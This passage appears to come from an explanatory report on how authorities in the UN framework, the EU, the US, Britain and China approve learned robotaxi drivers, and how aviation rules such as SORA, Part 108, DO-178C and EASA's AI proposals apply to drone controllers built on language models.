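2. Test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that the test tools are credible.
3. Write a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
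4. Fit a data recorder that stores safety-relevant information for later oversight.
5. Monitor the vehicles in service and report significant safety events to the authorities.

A technician can measure a headlamp's brightness and compare it with a limit, but driving involves too many situations to test this way. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A robotaxi that fails to give way at one crossing in 100 would still pass all of 100 track tests about 37% of the time, so although an authority's own tests can catch a bad system, passing them doesn't establish that a system is good. Most of the evidence has to come from the manufacturer, and the authority's main job is to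 look for weaknesses in it.

This gives a lot of power to the individual assessor, and two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. Governments are writing a guidance document to help them interpret the rules more consistently, but they don't plan to adopt it until March 2027, by which time the first applications could already be under way. In September the British delegation also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its paper.

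### A competent and careful human driver

The general standard is that the system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The rules don't define that level with a number. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single, bright-line performance metric.

Manufacturers have to explain how they determined the standard and applied it. The proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* mentions two kinds of approach. In one, the manufacturer compares the system with a reference driver. The other is based on behaviour and starts from what good drivers do. The proposal does not rank one above the other, but they can lead to different verdicts.

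Suppose a robotaxi and a reference driver each pass a stopped bus at 50 kilometres an hour. The robotaxi reacts in 0.3 seconds and the reference driver in 0.75, and both brake at 7.5 m/s². Including reaction time, the robotaxi needs 17 metres to stop and the reference driver 23. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, the robotaxi hits the child at about 20 kilometres an hour and the reference driver at about 40. The robotaxi clearly does better, but a careful driver would have slowed to 30 kilometres an hour before reaching the bus and stopped within 11 metres, even with the slower reaction. A reference driver who differs from the robotaxi only in reaction time is competent but not careful. The integrator should therefore include the choice of speed in the comparison, and an assessor should check that it is included.

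Carmakers in the United States have a different objection to the standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold there, supported ratifying the GTR but objected that it defines no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence. It wants objective metrics for particular scenarios instead. The complaint is strong in a country where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, because they need to know exactly what they are certifying and have no approval authority to ask further questions. But published metrics would encourage developers to train for them, much as the rule-based planners in earlier comparisons were built around the benchmark's scoring formula.

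Other requirements in the January draft were absolute: the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance calls the first unachievable, citing blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the distance a vehicle needs to stop, and asks for a standard based on unreasonable risk instead. The word "cause" already excludes some of these cases, such as when another car runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi. It doesn't exclude collisions caused by rare perception errors, so the authority has to decide the maximum rate of such errors it will accept.

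The Alliance also questions a requirement to stay put after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directs otherwise, because help takes a long time to arrive in many parts of America. The requirement is also difficult for a vision-language-action model (VLA), because the model has to recognise a police officer, follow the officer's gestures and ignore a bystander who waves the car on. An assessor would want separate evidence of each ability.

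The list of road users is still unsettled. In May, Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The governments postponed the question. An annex to the draft already listed animal behaviours alongside those of pedestrians and cyclists, so manufacturers can't ignore animals such as deer.

### One opaque model under neutral rules

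The new rules are technology neutral, so the same requirements apply to a chain of separate programs and to one end-to-end network. This makes sense because pedestrians need the same protection whichever design a car uses. A special rule for end-to-end systems would also have to define them, and since most companies combine learned and conventional components, many could avoid the rule by describing their systems differently.

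In October 2026, Japan nevertheless asked the other governments to consider whether such systems need provisions of their own. According to its paper, end-to-end driving responds flexibly to traffic and costs less because the cars depend less on high-definition maps. The paper also lists three concerns: outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision, its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposes identifying the issues, discussing possible requirements and only then drafting amendments.

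Reproducibility is the easiest of the three to deal with. A regulator could require the car to record what engineers need to replay a decision, including the exact model version, without specifying how to design a driving model.

Finding the cause is harder, and it affects whether anyone can verify a repair. Suppose a robotaxi fails to yield in one of every 1,000 encounters of a certain type. In a conventional stack, engineers might trace this to a perception program that loses track of people behind railings, correct the program and test that function separately. With an end-to-end model, they might add such scenes to the training data and then run 500 tests. If the retraining had no effect at all, the model would still pass every test with probability

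$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61.$$

Showing, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate had fallen below the old one would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Neutral rules can therefore work reasonably well for judging whether a car performs well enough overall, but they give an assessor less help in deciding whether a particular fault is gone.

The VLA's written explanation may not give the real cause of the vehicle's behaviour, so an authority could instead ask for tests that remove the railing from the scene, leave the pedestrian, and check whether the behaviour changes. Such tests would also work on conventional software, so a rule requiring them could apply to both kinds of system.

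### The Dutch proposal and the industry's position

The Netherlands has proposed regulating the organisation that builds the model. Its October 2026 paper describes an AI management system covering training data, model development, validation, changes and monitoring in use. This would add to the management systems that carmakers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The Dutch argue that it would remove the need for AI test procedures for individual products and for renewed approval of model updates.

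An audit of this sort can find problems that driving tests miss. If a developer tested the model on scenes that were also in its training data, the pass rate would look excellent, and an auditor could find out why only by checking the data records. But a company with exemplary records can still train a bad model. The Alliance similarly writes of the UN rules in general that "process regulation does not establish a safety performance floor". The Dutch proposal would therefore be useful alongside evidence about how the car drives, but it would be a poor substitute for that evidence.

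The international carmakers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA welcomed the June rules, saying they combine a high level of safety with room for innovation. CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) addresses the wording of the draft GTR's statement on artificial intelligence. In April 2026 the two associations gave a separate UN working group a catalogue of 14 AI risks, while the group's own catalogue that month had 23, including black-box behaviour and distribution shift, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain proposed adding six organisational risks, such as poor management of changes and suppliers. The shorter catalogue is not necessarily weaker, since risks can overlap.

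That working group writes reference material and cannot impose duties on manufacturers. In its April draft, the group conceded that existing regulations may need evaluation to deal with testing and updating AI. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that governments have since extended the group's mandate by a year and that it should submit a formal document in June 2027.

Binding changes will take longer. Governments have put end-to-end systems on the agenda for the second phase of work on Regulation 185 and GTR 26. They expect at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 185 will have taken about a year to go from the equivalent stage to entry into force. At the same pace, the first special requirements for end-to-end driving would apply from early 2029 and the second from early 2030, and companies will build and replace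 several generations of driving models before then.

### Four jurisdictions

The UN rules leave each government to decide who may run a driverless service and where. The table compares four approaches.

| Jurisdiction | Decision before driverless service | Standard for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type approval, plus national permission to operate | No unreasonable risk |
| United States | Self-certification, plus permits in some states | No federal standard for automated driving |
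| Great Britain | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once in operation | Safe and legal, by reference to careful and competent drivers |
| China | Government approval | National rules based on the draft GTR, with more detail |

The EU had rules for driverless vehicles well before the UN did. Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers apply for approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The robotaxi would come under the first. The original regulation allowed only small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. That is enough to serve a large city, but not enough to repay the cost of developing a new car model.

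The UN rules set no numerical limit on deaths, but a footnote to this regulation gives an indicative one of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, this is one death per 250 million miles. To show from driving alone that its cars meet the limit, a company would need about 750 million miles without a death, or nearly four years at the rate Waymo's fleet was driving in early 2026. No new entrant could prove this before approval, though the limit can still guide a safety case.

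Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its type-approval system soon after adoption. Approval would not entitle a company to operate everywhere, because member states regulate local traffic and passenger services.

### The AI Act and vehicles

Article 2(2) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts robotaxis from almost all of the Act's duties for high-risk AI. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, and makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The exemption applies to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the type-approval regulations for cars and the aviation regulation, as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft.

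The remaining provisions require the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain technical rules under the sector laws. Articles 107 and 109 cover vehicles, and Article 108 covers aviation. The robotaxi's maker therefore has no direct duty under the Act to provide human oversight. It would have one only if the Commission wrote it into the vehicle rules, and Regulation 2022/1426 predates the Act by two years.

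The exclusion makes sense for a driving system, since two authorities could otherwise demand incompatible changes to the same brake command. It also makes the sector rules more important, because if they contain no requirements for training data, the AI Act doesn't fill the gap. Changing the start dates of the Act's high-risk duties would make little difference to the robotaxi, because most of those duties don't apply to it. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model to the integrator may still have duties for the model itself.

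### Sweden's objection to speeding

Tesla sought European approval for its supervised system through the Dutch vehicle authority. The driver must watch the road and remains responsible, so the system counts as driver assistance and falls outside Regulation 185. Sweden objected that the system can exceed speed limits. Whether to allow this will also be a question for driverless cars.

One argument for letting the car exceed the speed limit is that, on a road where everyone drives 10 kilometres an hour over it, a car that keeps to the limit may provoke risky overtaking. A supervising driver can also choose to drive faster, as in any other car. But the added danger is easy to underestimate. Suppose two cars, one travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the other at 60, start reacting at the same point, and both take 0.3 seconds to react and brake at 7.5 m/s². The faster car is still travelling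 at about 36 kilometres an hour when it reaches the place where the slower one stops.

Sweden's position is even stronger for a robotaxi, because no driver has chosen the speed. An authority that approved the car would be approving a machine that its maker designed to break the law. The draft UN rule requires a system to comply with traffic rules, which leaves little room for such a design. It leaves more room for brief exceptions that traffic law itself allows, such as crossing a line when an officer directs traffic around a crash.

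Sweden can refuse to accept another EU country's provisional approval of a learned driver, but it can't block EU-wide authorisation on its own. Under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, a national authority can provisionally approve new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The approval is valid only in that authority's country unless other countries choose to accept it. A committee of member states then votes by qualified majority on whether to authorise the technology across the EU.

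### Self-certification in the United States

No US federal agency approves how a robotaxi drives. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which by law must be objective. As of May 2026, none of these standards covered automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. A company that adds a learned driver to an ordinary car can therefore comply with every federal standard without showing anyone how well the car drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate once the car is on the road and require a recall.

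A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to get on the road, because several standards assume that somebody will use them. In July 2026, NHTSA gave a conditional exemption to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi has neither. Federal law has generally limited such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Tesla has declared that its car without these controls complies with the standards, so it would not need an exemption. Neither the exemption nor the declaration involves approving the model that drives the vehicle.

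NHTSA also plans standards for how automated vehicles behave. On 31 July it began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies, work zones, and police and fire crews. Comments are due to close in July 2027. The United States voted for GTR 26, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then follows its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and must give written notice if it cannot do so.

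That process could be long. The Alliance argues that safety management systems and safety cases regulate a company's internal processes, which are beyond the traditional scope of federal standards. Traffic law is another obstacle, since states and cities write it and often leave room for judgement. The Alliance doubts that any mechanism could codify a different software version for every jurisdiction. But a robotaxi company has to make its cars follow local law anyway, so the difficulty is in writing a federal test rather than in the driving.

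Some states add their own requirements to the federal standards. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and for deployment, and a company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Rules from April 2026 add a safety case to the department's process. An integrator can therefore face a process much closer to European approval in San Francisco than in a state with no permit system, even though the federal standards are the same.

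### Great Britain and China

Parliament set a self-driving test in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle passes if its designers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The robotaxis that Wayve operates in London with drivers on board therefore do not yet travel autonomously in this sense.

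Under the Act, a vehicle drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This is more realistic than the UN draft's absolute wording, and it lets an authority compare measured infraction rates. It also covers infractions that rarely cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable, and a fleet with a low rate per mile could commit many infractions a day.

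Ministers have to set out principles for applying the test. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety to improve overall. Robotaxis could meet the first aim and still make roads more dangerous if they mainly replaced train journeys. The UK government (2026) published a draft statement of the principles in June, which covers the UN regulation, careful and competent behaviours, and safety outcomes. The government has been aiming to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act also provides for separate permits for automated passenger services.

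China is a party to the 1998 agreement and voted for the GTR. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative said in January that the corresponding national regulation builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions. More detailed rules make it easier to compare manufacturers' test results, but harder for a manufacturer to rely on an unusual safety argument. They could also require tests that suit conventional software better than a single network. A foreign company with a safety case for Regulation 185 could probably reuse much of it in China, but could not assume it would be sufficient.

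### The robotaxi's application

Suppose the integrator applies for approval under Regulation 185 after it takes effect. The operational design domain (ODD) covers one city, in dry weather or rain but not snow, at speeds of up to 50 kilometres an hour. The integrator bought the VLA from a supplier and added its own monitor and braking system.

Auditing the integrator's safety management system is difficult because some of the evidence, such as proof that the training data includes wheelchair users, is in the supplier's records. In October, a paper from Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency examined whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, as they already do for tyres and lighting. An auditor could then examine the supplier once instead of once for every car model. The paper also lists risks: the requirements could be hard to divide, companies might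 withhold information from one another, and legal responsibility might become unclear. Whether or not separate approval becomes available, the integrator should get access to the supplier's data and test records before signing the purchase contract.

Next, the integrator turns the robotaxi's four mission constraints into claims. Compliance with the speed limit and the ODD boundary is easy to measure. To show that the robotaxi gives way to someone about to step onto a crossing, the integrator needs a definition of "about to step", a set of realistic pedestrians and evidence that the simulator represents them correctly. The safety case also covers refusing dangerous passenger instructions, although the general requirements on collisions and traffic law do not mention conversations with passengers. An assessor who had only approved conventional systems might not think to ask about this.

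The authority then checks whether the scenario analysis covers the conditions that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, and runs confirmatory tests. Flooded streets are foreseeable in a city where it rains, and a burning vehicle probably is too. For hazards that nobody listed, the assessor can examine what the car does when it fails to recognise something in its path, and whether the monitor has its own sensors. The integrator also has to show that the car can reach a safe stopping place if the VLA fails.

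If the authority grants approval, other countries that apply the regulation should recognise it. But recognition doesn't extend the ODD, so a car approved for one German city would not be ready for left-hand traffic in Japan. The integrator would still have to do the technical work for each new place and obtain any local permission to carry passengers. The duty to monitor and report begins after launch.

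### After the model is retrained

Suppose one of the robotaxis later drives into a flooded underpass with nobody on board. The integrator adds flood scenes to the training data and trains a new version of the VLA. The change is meant only to improve how the car handles floods, but it could also make the car worse at crossings.

A paper for the UN working group on AI treats this as a new system version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess the version again, then release it through a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, the existing regulation on vehicle software. The paper also rules out incremental learning in the field for regulated safety systems, so a robotaxi may not adjust its own parameters as it drives. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, an earlier UN draft from 2023 would have required renewed certification before an update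 could significantly change certified functions.

"Significantly" is hard to define for a learned driver. In conventional software, engineers can often show that a change to the parking program doesn't affect the code for crossings, but they can't divide up a single network this way. If every changed parameter counted as significant, each retraining would need a new assessment, and if only a change in the intended function counted, almost none would. Governments have put thresholds for system updates on the agenda for the second phase. Until then, manufacturers and authorities will have to agree on many cases individually.

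Delay has a cost as well. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has one flood incident in every 10,000 car-days, and reassessment takes 90 days. The old version would be expected to cause

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 90}{10{,}000} = 9$$

more incidents during the wait. The integrator shouldn't simply accept these. It can close underpasses to the fleet during heavy rain, which restricts the ODD without changing the model, and lift the restriction once the authority has accepted the new version.

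The Dutch proposal would remove the wait by relying on the company's audited procedure for changes. This could work for small updates if the procedure includes limits that the authority has accepted in advance. For example, the limits might require the new version to keep the same ODD and independent monitor, do no worse on any mission constraint, and go to 20 cars before the other 980. The integrator would only have to notify the authority of an update that met these limits, but would have to apply again for one that exceeded any of them, such as an extension of the service to snow. The limits would have to concern measured behaviour, because the number of changed parameters is almost no guide to risk.

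The same update would have different consequences elsewhere. In the United States, the manufacturer needs no prior federal approval for it, although the original flood fault may require a recall. California could become involved if the update extended the conditions that a permit covers. In Great Britain, the Act makes the company behind an authorised vehicle responsible for ensuring that it keeps passing the self-driving test. An operator with cars in all three places may well run three versions of the model at once, each with its own safety record.

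## Getting a learned drone controller approved to fly

Road authorities mostly ask whether a driving system is safe enough for the places and conditions its maker has listed. Aviation authorities first ask how many people a flight could hurt if something went wrong, then demand evidence in proportion, so the same delivery drone needs far more evidence over a city centre than over farmland.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to treat learned software the same way. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how heavily the operation relies on the AI. An operator relies on a language model much less when ordinary software can reject the routes it drafts than when the model's waypoints go straight to the autopilot.

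### The EU's open, specific and certified categories

EU Regulation 2019/947 sorts civil drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay in the pilot's sight, fly no higher than 120 metres and drop nothing. The certified category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those that carry passengers, and its rules are much like those for crewed aircraft. The specific category covers the flights in between. The delivery drone belongs there because it flies out of its operator's sight.

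An operator in the specific category usually has to assess the risk of its operation and apply to the national aviation authority for permission. The standard method is the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA has adopted a European version of SORA 2.5 as an acceptable means of compliance. An operator may therefore propose another method, but would have to persuade the authority that it is as good.

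Under EASA's *SORA AMC GM to Part-UAS Issue 1 Amendment 3*, the national authority assesses the operator's safety case and may accept it in whole or in part, while EASA is responsible for verifying the drone's design. The drone's software could therefore delay approval even if the operator has an excellent plan for its flights.

### The delivery drone under SORA

SORA begins with the people on the ground. The operator looks up the drone's size and speed and the population density below the route, and gets a ground risk class. A simplified calculation shows why density matters so much. Suppose the drone crashes $\lambda$ times per flight hour and strikes an area $A$ when it lands. If $\rho$ people per square metre live below it and a share $s$ of them are outdoors, the expected number of people hit per hour is

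$$E = \lambda\, A\, \rho\, s.$$

In an invented example, a crashing drone hits anyone outdoors within an area of 8 square metres, and a tenth of the population is outdoors. If the authority tolerated one person hit per million flight hours, the drone could crash once every 1,600 hours over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, and once every 16 hours over farmland with 20. An operator that makes 200 quarter-hour deliveries a day flies 50 hours a day, so even the limit for the town would allow a crash about once a month. SORA uses classes, so operators don't have to do this calculation.

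The operator can lower the ground risk by choosing routes over fewer people or fitting a parachute. In the calculation, a parachute that makes nine out of ten crashes harmless would allow ten times as many crashes. That allowance depends on the parachute opening even when the flight computer has failed, so its trigger should not run on that computer.

The next risk is hitting another aircraft. Few aeroplanes fly below 120 metres, but the hospital's helicopter descends through the same air as the drone. Planning a route outside the closed airspace reduces this risk before departure, and a system that detects and avoids other aircraft reduces it during the flight.

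SORA combines the two risks into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives for areas such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design. The operator may only have to declare that it meets a lenient objective, but an independent party must confirm the evidence for a strict one.

Several of these requirements reach the drone's software, but they do not all reach the language model.

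| Requirement | What the software has to do | What the language model has to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce harm on the ground | Open the parachute when control is lost | Nothing, if the trigger is separate |
| Avoid other aircraft | Detect them, or receive their positions, and move away | Nothing, because it is too slow |
| Stay in the approved area | Stop the drone or end the flight at the boundary | A bad route could take the drone there |
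| Tolerate likely faults | Keep flying safely when a component fails | A missing or garbled route must not upset the autopilot |
| Support the remote crew | Show clearly what the drone is doing and catch crew mistakes | The dispatcher must be able to understand its plan |

The third requirement, which SORA calls containment, is the most important for a learned controller. It gets stricter when the ground next to the approved area is more crowded. In the strict form, no single failure may take the drone out of the area and the buffer around it, and developers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could do so directly. If the autopilot follows whatever waypoints it receives, that software includes the language model, and no recognised standard fits it. If an independent geofence can stop the drone, a bad route alone cannot take it out of the area and buffer, and the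 developer can apply the standard to the geofence.

This arrangement helps less with the constraint on people under the parcel. The drone can lower a parcel onto somebody while inside its approved area, so even perfect containment would not prevent the injury. The operator needs separate evidence that the camera network can detect people in the drop area.

### Part 107 and the remote pilot

American rules for small drones rely on a pilot rather than the risk assessment used in the EU's specific category. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finalised Part 107 in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms), according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. A certificated remote pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it obeys the rules. With limited exceptions, people must also be able to see it, according to Flying's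 *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

Part 107 requires no airworthiness certificate and sets no software standard. A hobbyist with the right licence could connect a language model to an autopilot and legally fly the drone over an empty field, as long as the pilot could take over. An empty field is a sensible place to test such a system. Near the hospital, the pilot's ability to take over is a weak safeguard, because a pilot watching from 300 metres away can't judge whether the drone is 10 or 30 metres from an invisible fence.

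The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies that fly beyond line of sight have therefore had to operate under the rules for air carriers, usually with exemptions from parts of those rules written for crewed aircraft.

### The proposed Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Small or lower-risk operators would need a permit, and larger ones would need a certificate and a safety management system. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that the drone's maker would declare that it complies with consensus standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. This is closer to how American carmakers certify their own cars than to how the FAA approves airliners. The committees that write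 the standards would largely decide what a maker has to prove about a learned controller, though the FAA would still have to accept the standards.

The proposal also moves responsibility from a pilot to the operating company. An operations supervisor would oversee the flights, and a flight coordinator would watch the drones, possibly several at once. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* notes that the company, rather than the FAA, would have to make sure its supervisors are qualified. Coordinators would give the automation high-level commands and have almost no way to fly by hand. Industry groups objected to this, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

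Their objection is stronger for a learned controller than for a conventional one. If a language model misreads an order and sends the drone towards the wrong side of the river, the coordinator can perhaps tell the drone to hold, return or land, but can't steer it around an obstacle that the automation has missed. However, someone watching ten drones would rarely take over in time anyway, and the maker might be tempted to rely on a manual mode. ASTM's *AC377 Safety Intent White Paper* similarly says that the design of any uncrewed aircraft must ensure safe performance without relying on a pilot.

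The drone's task also depends on which aircraft must yield to it. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving a heliport. A helicopter approaching the hospital would keep its right of way even if it broadcast nothing, so a drone that relied on broadcasts alone could fail to avoid it. The operator would need cameras, radar or a reliable warning from the hospital, so a learned vision system might become part of the safety evidence.

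The FAA must by law issue the final rule by 7 December 2026, and the White House has been reviewing it since 10 July, according to AVweb. The agency has already missed a presidential deadline of 1 February. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026) reports that in July the transport department's chief of staff said the final rule would be close to the public version. He also said the department wanted to avoid rules so prescriptive that they would exclude new technology. That could help developers of learned controllers, although it leaves open what evidence would be enough for approval.

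### Why DO-178C does not fit learned weights

DO-178C is the standard that aviation authorities accept for software on certified aircraft. The strictest of its five levels is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A small delivery drone will rarely have to meet the full standard, but DO-178C shows what aviation engineers normally mean by assured software.

The developer starts with a requirement, such as "fly no higher than 120 metres", and derives a more detailed one from it, such as "the autopilot must stop climbing at 115 metres". A programmer implements the detailed requirement in a few lines of code, and a tester runs them at 114, 115 and 116 metres. Reviewers can then check that every requirement has code and tests, and that all the code traces back to a requirement. Ferrando lists this traceability as part of the evidence needed for certification.

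With a language model, reviewers can trace a requirement only one step. The height limit may be a sentence in the prompt, but nobody can identify the weights that implement it. They also can't tell which requirement a given weight serves, so they can't rule out behaviour that no one asked for.

DO-178C also measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose the drone must return if it is too high or its battery is too low. At the strictest level, the tester has to show that each condition can change the result independently, which takes three tests: neither condition true, only the first true and only the second true. In a neural network, the code is mostly multiplication and addition, and a single input may run nearly every line. The meaningful differences lie in which of its units are active. A network with 1,000 simple on-off units has up to

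$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$$

patterns of activity. Many of them can never occur, but nobody can list which, so "every line tested" means very little.

The standard remains useful for the program that runs the network, where it can help show that the drone's computer multiplies the weights correctly and on time. But running the network correctly doesn't fix flaws in what it has learned, such as ignoring people who are holding umbrellas.

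### EASA's proposal for learned systems

EASA's learning assurance approach draws much of the evidence from the data and the training process instead of the code. For the camera that detects people in the drop area, the developer would define the heights, light and weather in which it must work, show that the training images cover those conditions, and test the network on images not used in training. If the network made no misses on about 3,000 independent test images, that would support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The developer also has to repeat the tests on the drone's own computer, because shrinking a network to fit there can change its output.

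This suits a small camera network much better than a language model. The network's developer can examine 50,000 pictures of gardens and add the missing pictures of umbrellas. An integrator that buys a language model usually has no access to the text it learned from, and could not judge whether billions of documents represent a town's delivery routes. It can still test the finished planner thoroughly, but it cannot show that the training data was suitable. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also presents mostly narrow uses for drones, such as finding obstacles on a delivery pad and avoiding other aircraft.

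EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. It drafted them in response to the EU's AI Act, which leaves most requirements for aviation to the sector's own law. EASA describes them as detailed specifications that could later support AI across aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to individual fields of aviation. Until EASA completes that work, a drone maker can use the text to prepare but can't obtain an approval under it.

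EASA sorts AI by how much people leave to it. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it may act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real time. A language model that drafts a route for a dispatcher to approve would probably count as Level 1. A model that changes the route in flight fits Level 2 better if somebody supervises it, and would be Level 3 if nobody does. The 2025 proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2.

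EASA's proposal also leaves out generative AI for now, even at those levels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and postpones reinforcement learning, hybrid AI and generative AI. It excludes models that learn in service more firmly. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems. The drone blog 120magl says the proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

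EASA has gone further in a concept paper, which explores possible requirements without imposing any. In June EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 automation. According to an anonymous blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new issue also covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. If that summary is right, EASA is willing to discuss a language model that plans deliveries but would be much more wary of one that could crash the drone into a playground.

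The same post describes an idea called net safety benefit. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its developer could be required to provide one level less assurance, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. The drop-area camera is a plausible candidate, because a drone without one might lower parcels onto people more often. But weaker assurance also means weaker evidence that the benefit is real. The developer could collect better evidence by running the camera on existing deliveries without letting it control anything.

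A joint group of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, G-34/WG-114, has been drafting an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that is supposed to supply the detailed engineering process. The drafters have concentrated on models that finish training before use, and mainly on supervised learning. Such a standard would help with the camera network, but less with a language model, whose developer trains it on general text and then adjusts it with human feedback or rewards.

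The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance likewise separates "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on industry standards. The roadmap is a plan of work, so a manufacturer cannot show compliance with it. None of these documents yet gives manufacturers an established way to certify a generative flight controller. A fixed model is much more likely to be approved than one that learns from each delivery.

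### A verified monitor around an unapproved model

An integrator would like the authority to assess only the monitor, because nobody can yet certify the language model in the usual way. The geofence example suggests that the engineering case for this is good, but the legal position is less settled.

EASA's September paper comes closest in a sentence about AI tools in approved organisations: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Qualification here means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its job. A route planner in the dispatcher's office resembles such a tool, but EASA was not writing about flight controllers. Full verification would also be hard to achieve, because software can verify that a route avoids closed airspace and leaves enough battery, but it does not verify that the parcel is going to the right garden.

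According to mefby, EASA's new concept paper proposes an independent "operational oversight system" for some Level 3 operations, to do the monitoring that a person does at lower levels. This proposal is more relevant to a runtime monitor, though the account comes from a summary of a draft. The proposed oversight would add to the other assurance work, so the developer would still have to examine the model.

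Ferrando suggests that regulators may come to require runtime assurance for language models because nobody can verify the models' internals. He adds that certification frameworks must first change to recognise evidence gathered while a system runs, which implies that developers should not assume authorities already accept runtime monitors.

An authority can accept a verified monitor as grounds for approving an uncertified model in a particular case, but neither EASA nor the FAA gives applicants a general right to rely on one. This approach works best where the monitor covers the whole hazard. For the school fence, the integrator can show that the drone stops in time whatever route the model proposes. But to detect a person under the parcel, the monitor depends on a learned camera network, so the integrator still has to assure learned weights.

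In the United States, a consensus standard could make approval more predictable. ASTM's F3269 already describes how to bound an untrusted controller. The FAA would have to accept it, or a similar standard, as a way to comply with the final version of Part 108.

### Changing the model after approval

An EU operator must apply for an updated authorisation when it makes significant changes to the operation or to the safety measures listed in its authorisation. This gives the integrator a reason to be careful about what it claims the language model does. If the application lists the geofence, the parachute and the dispatcher's checks, and these work with any planner, the operator can argue that a new planner is a minor change. But if the operator received a lower ground risk rating because the model avoids crowded streets, the model is a safety measure and replacing it needs a fresh review.

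Suppose the old model sends 2% of flights over the market square and the new one sends 6%. Both obey every geofence, because the square is not closed airspace, but people there are now exposed to three times the share of flights. Before switching, the operator should compare both versions' routes on several thousand past orders, even if it concludes that it needs no new permission. This is harder with a hosted model, since the supplier may update it without asking the operator. The operator should use a fixed version, or at least have a contract that requires notice of updates.

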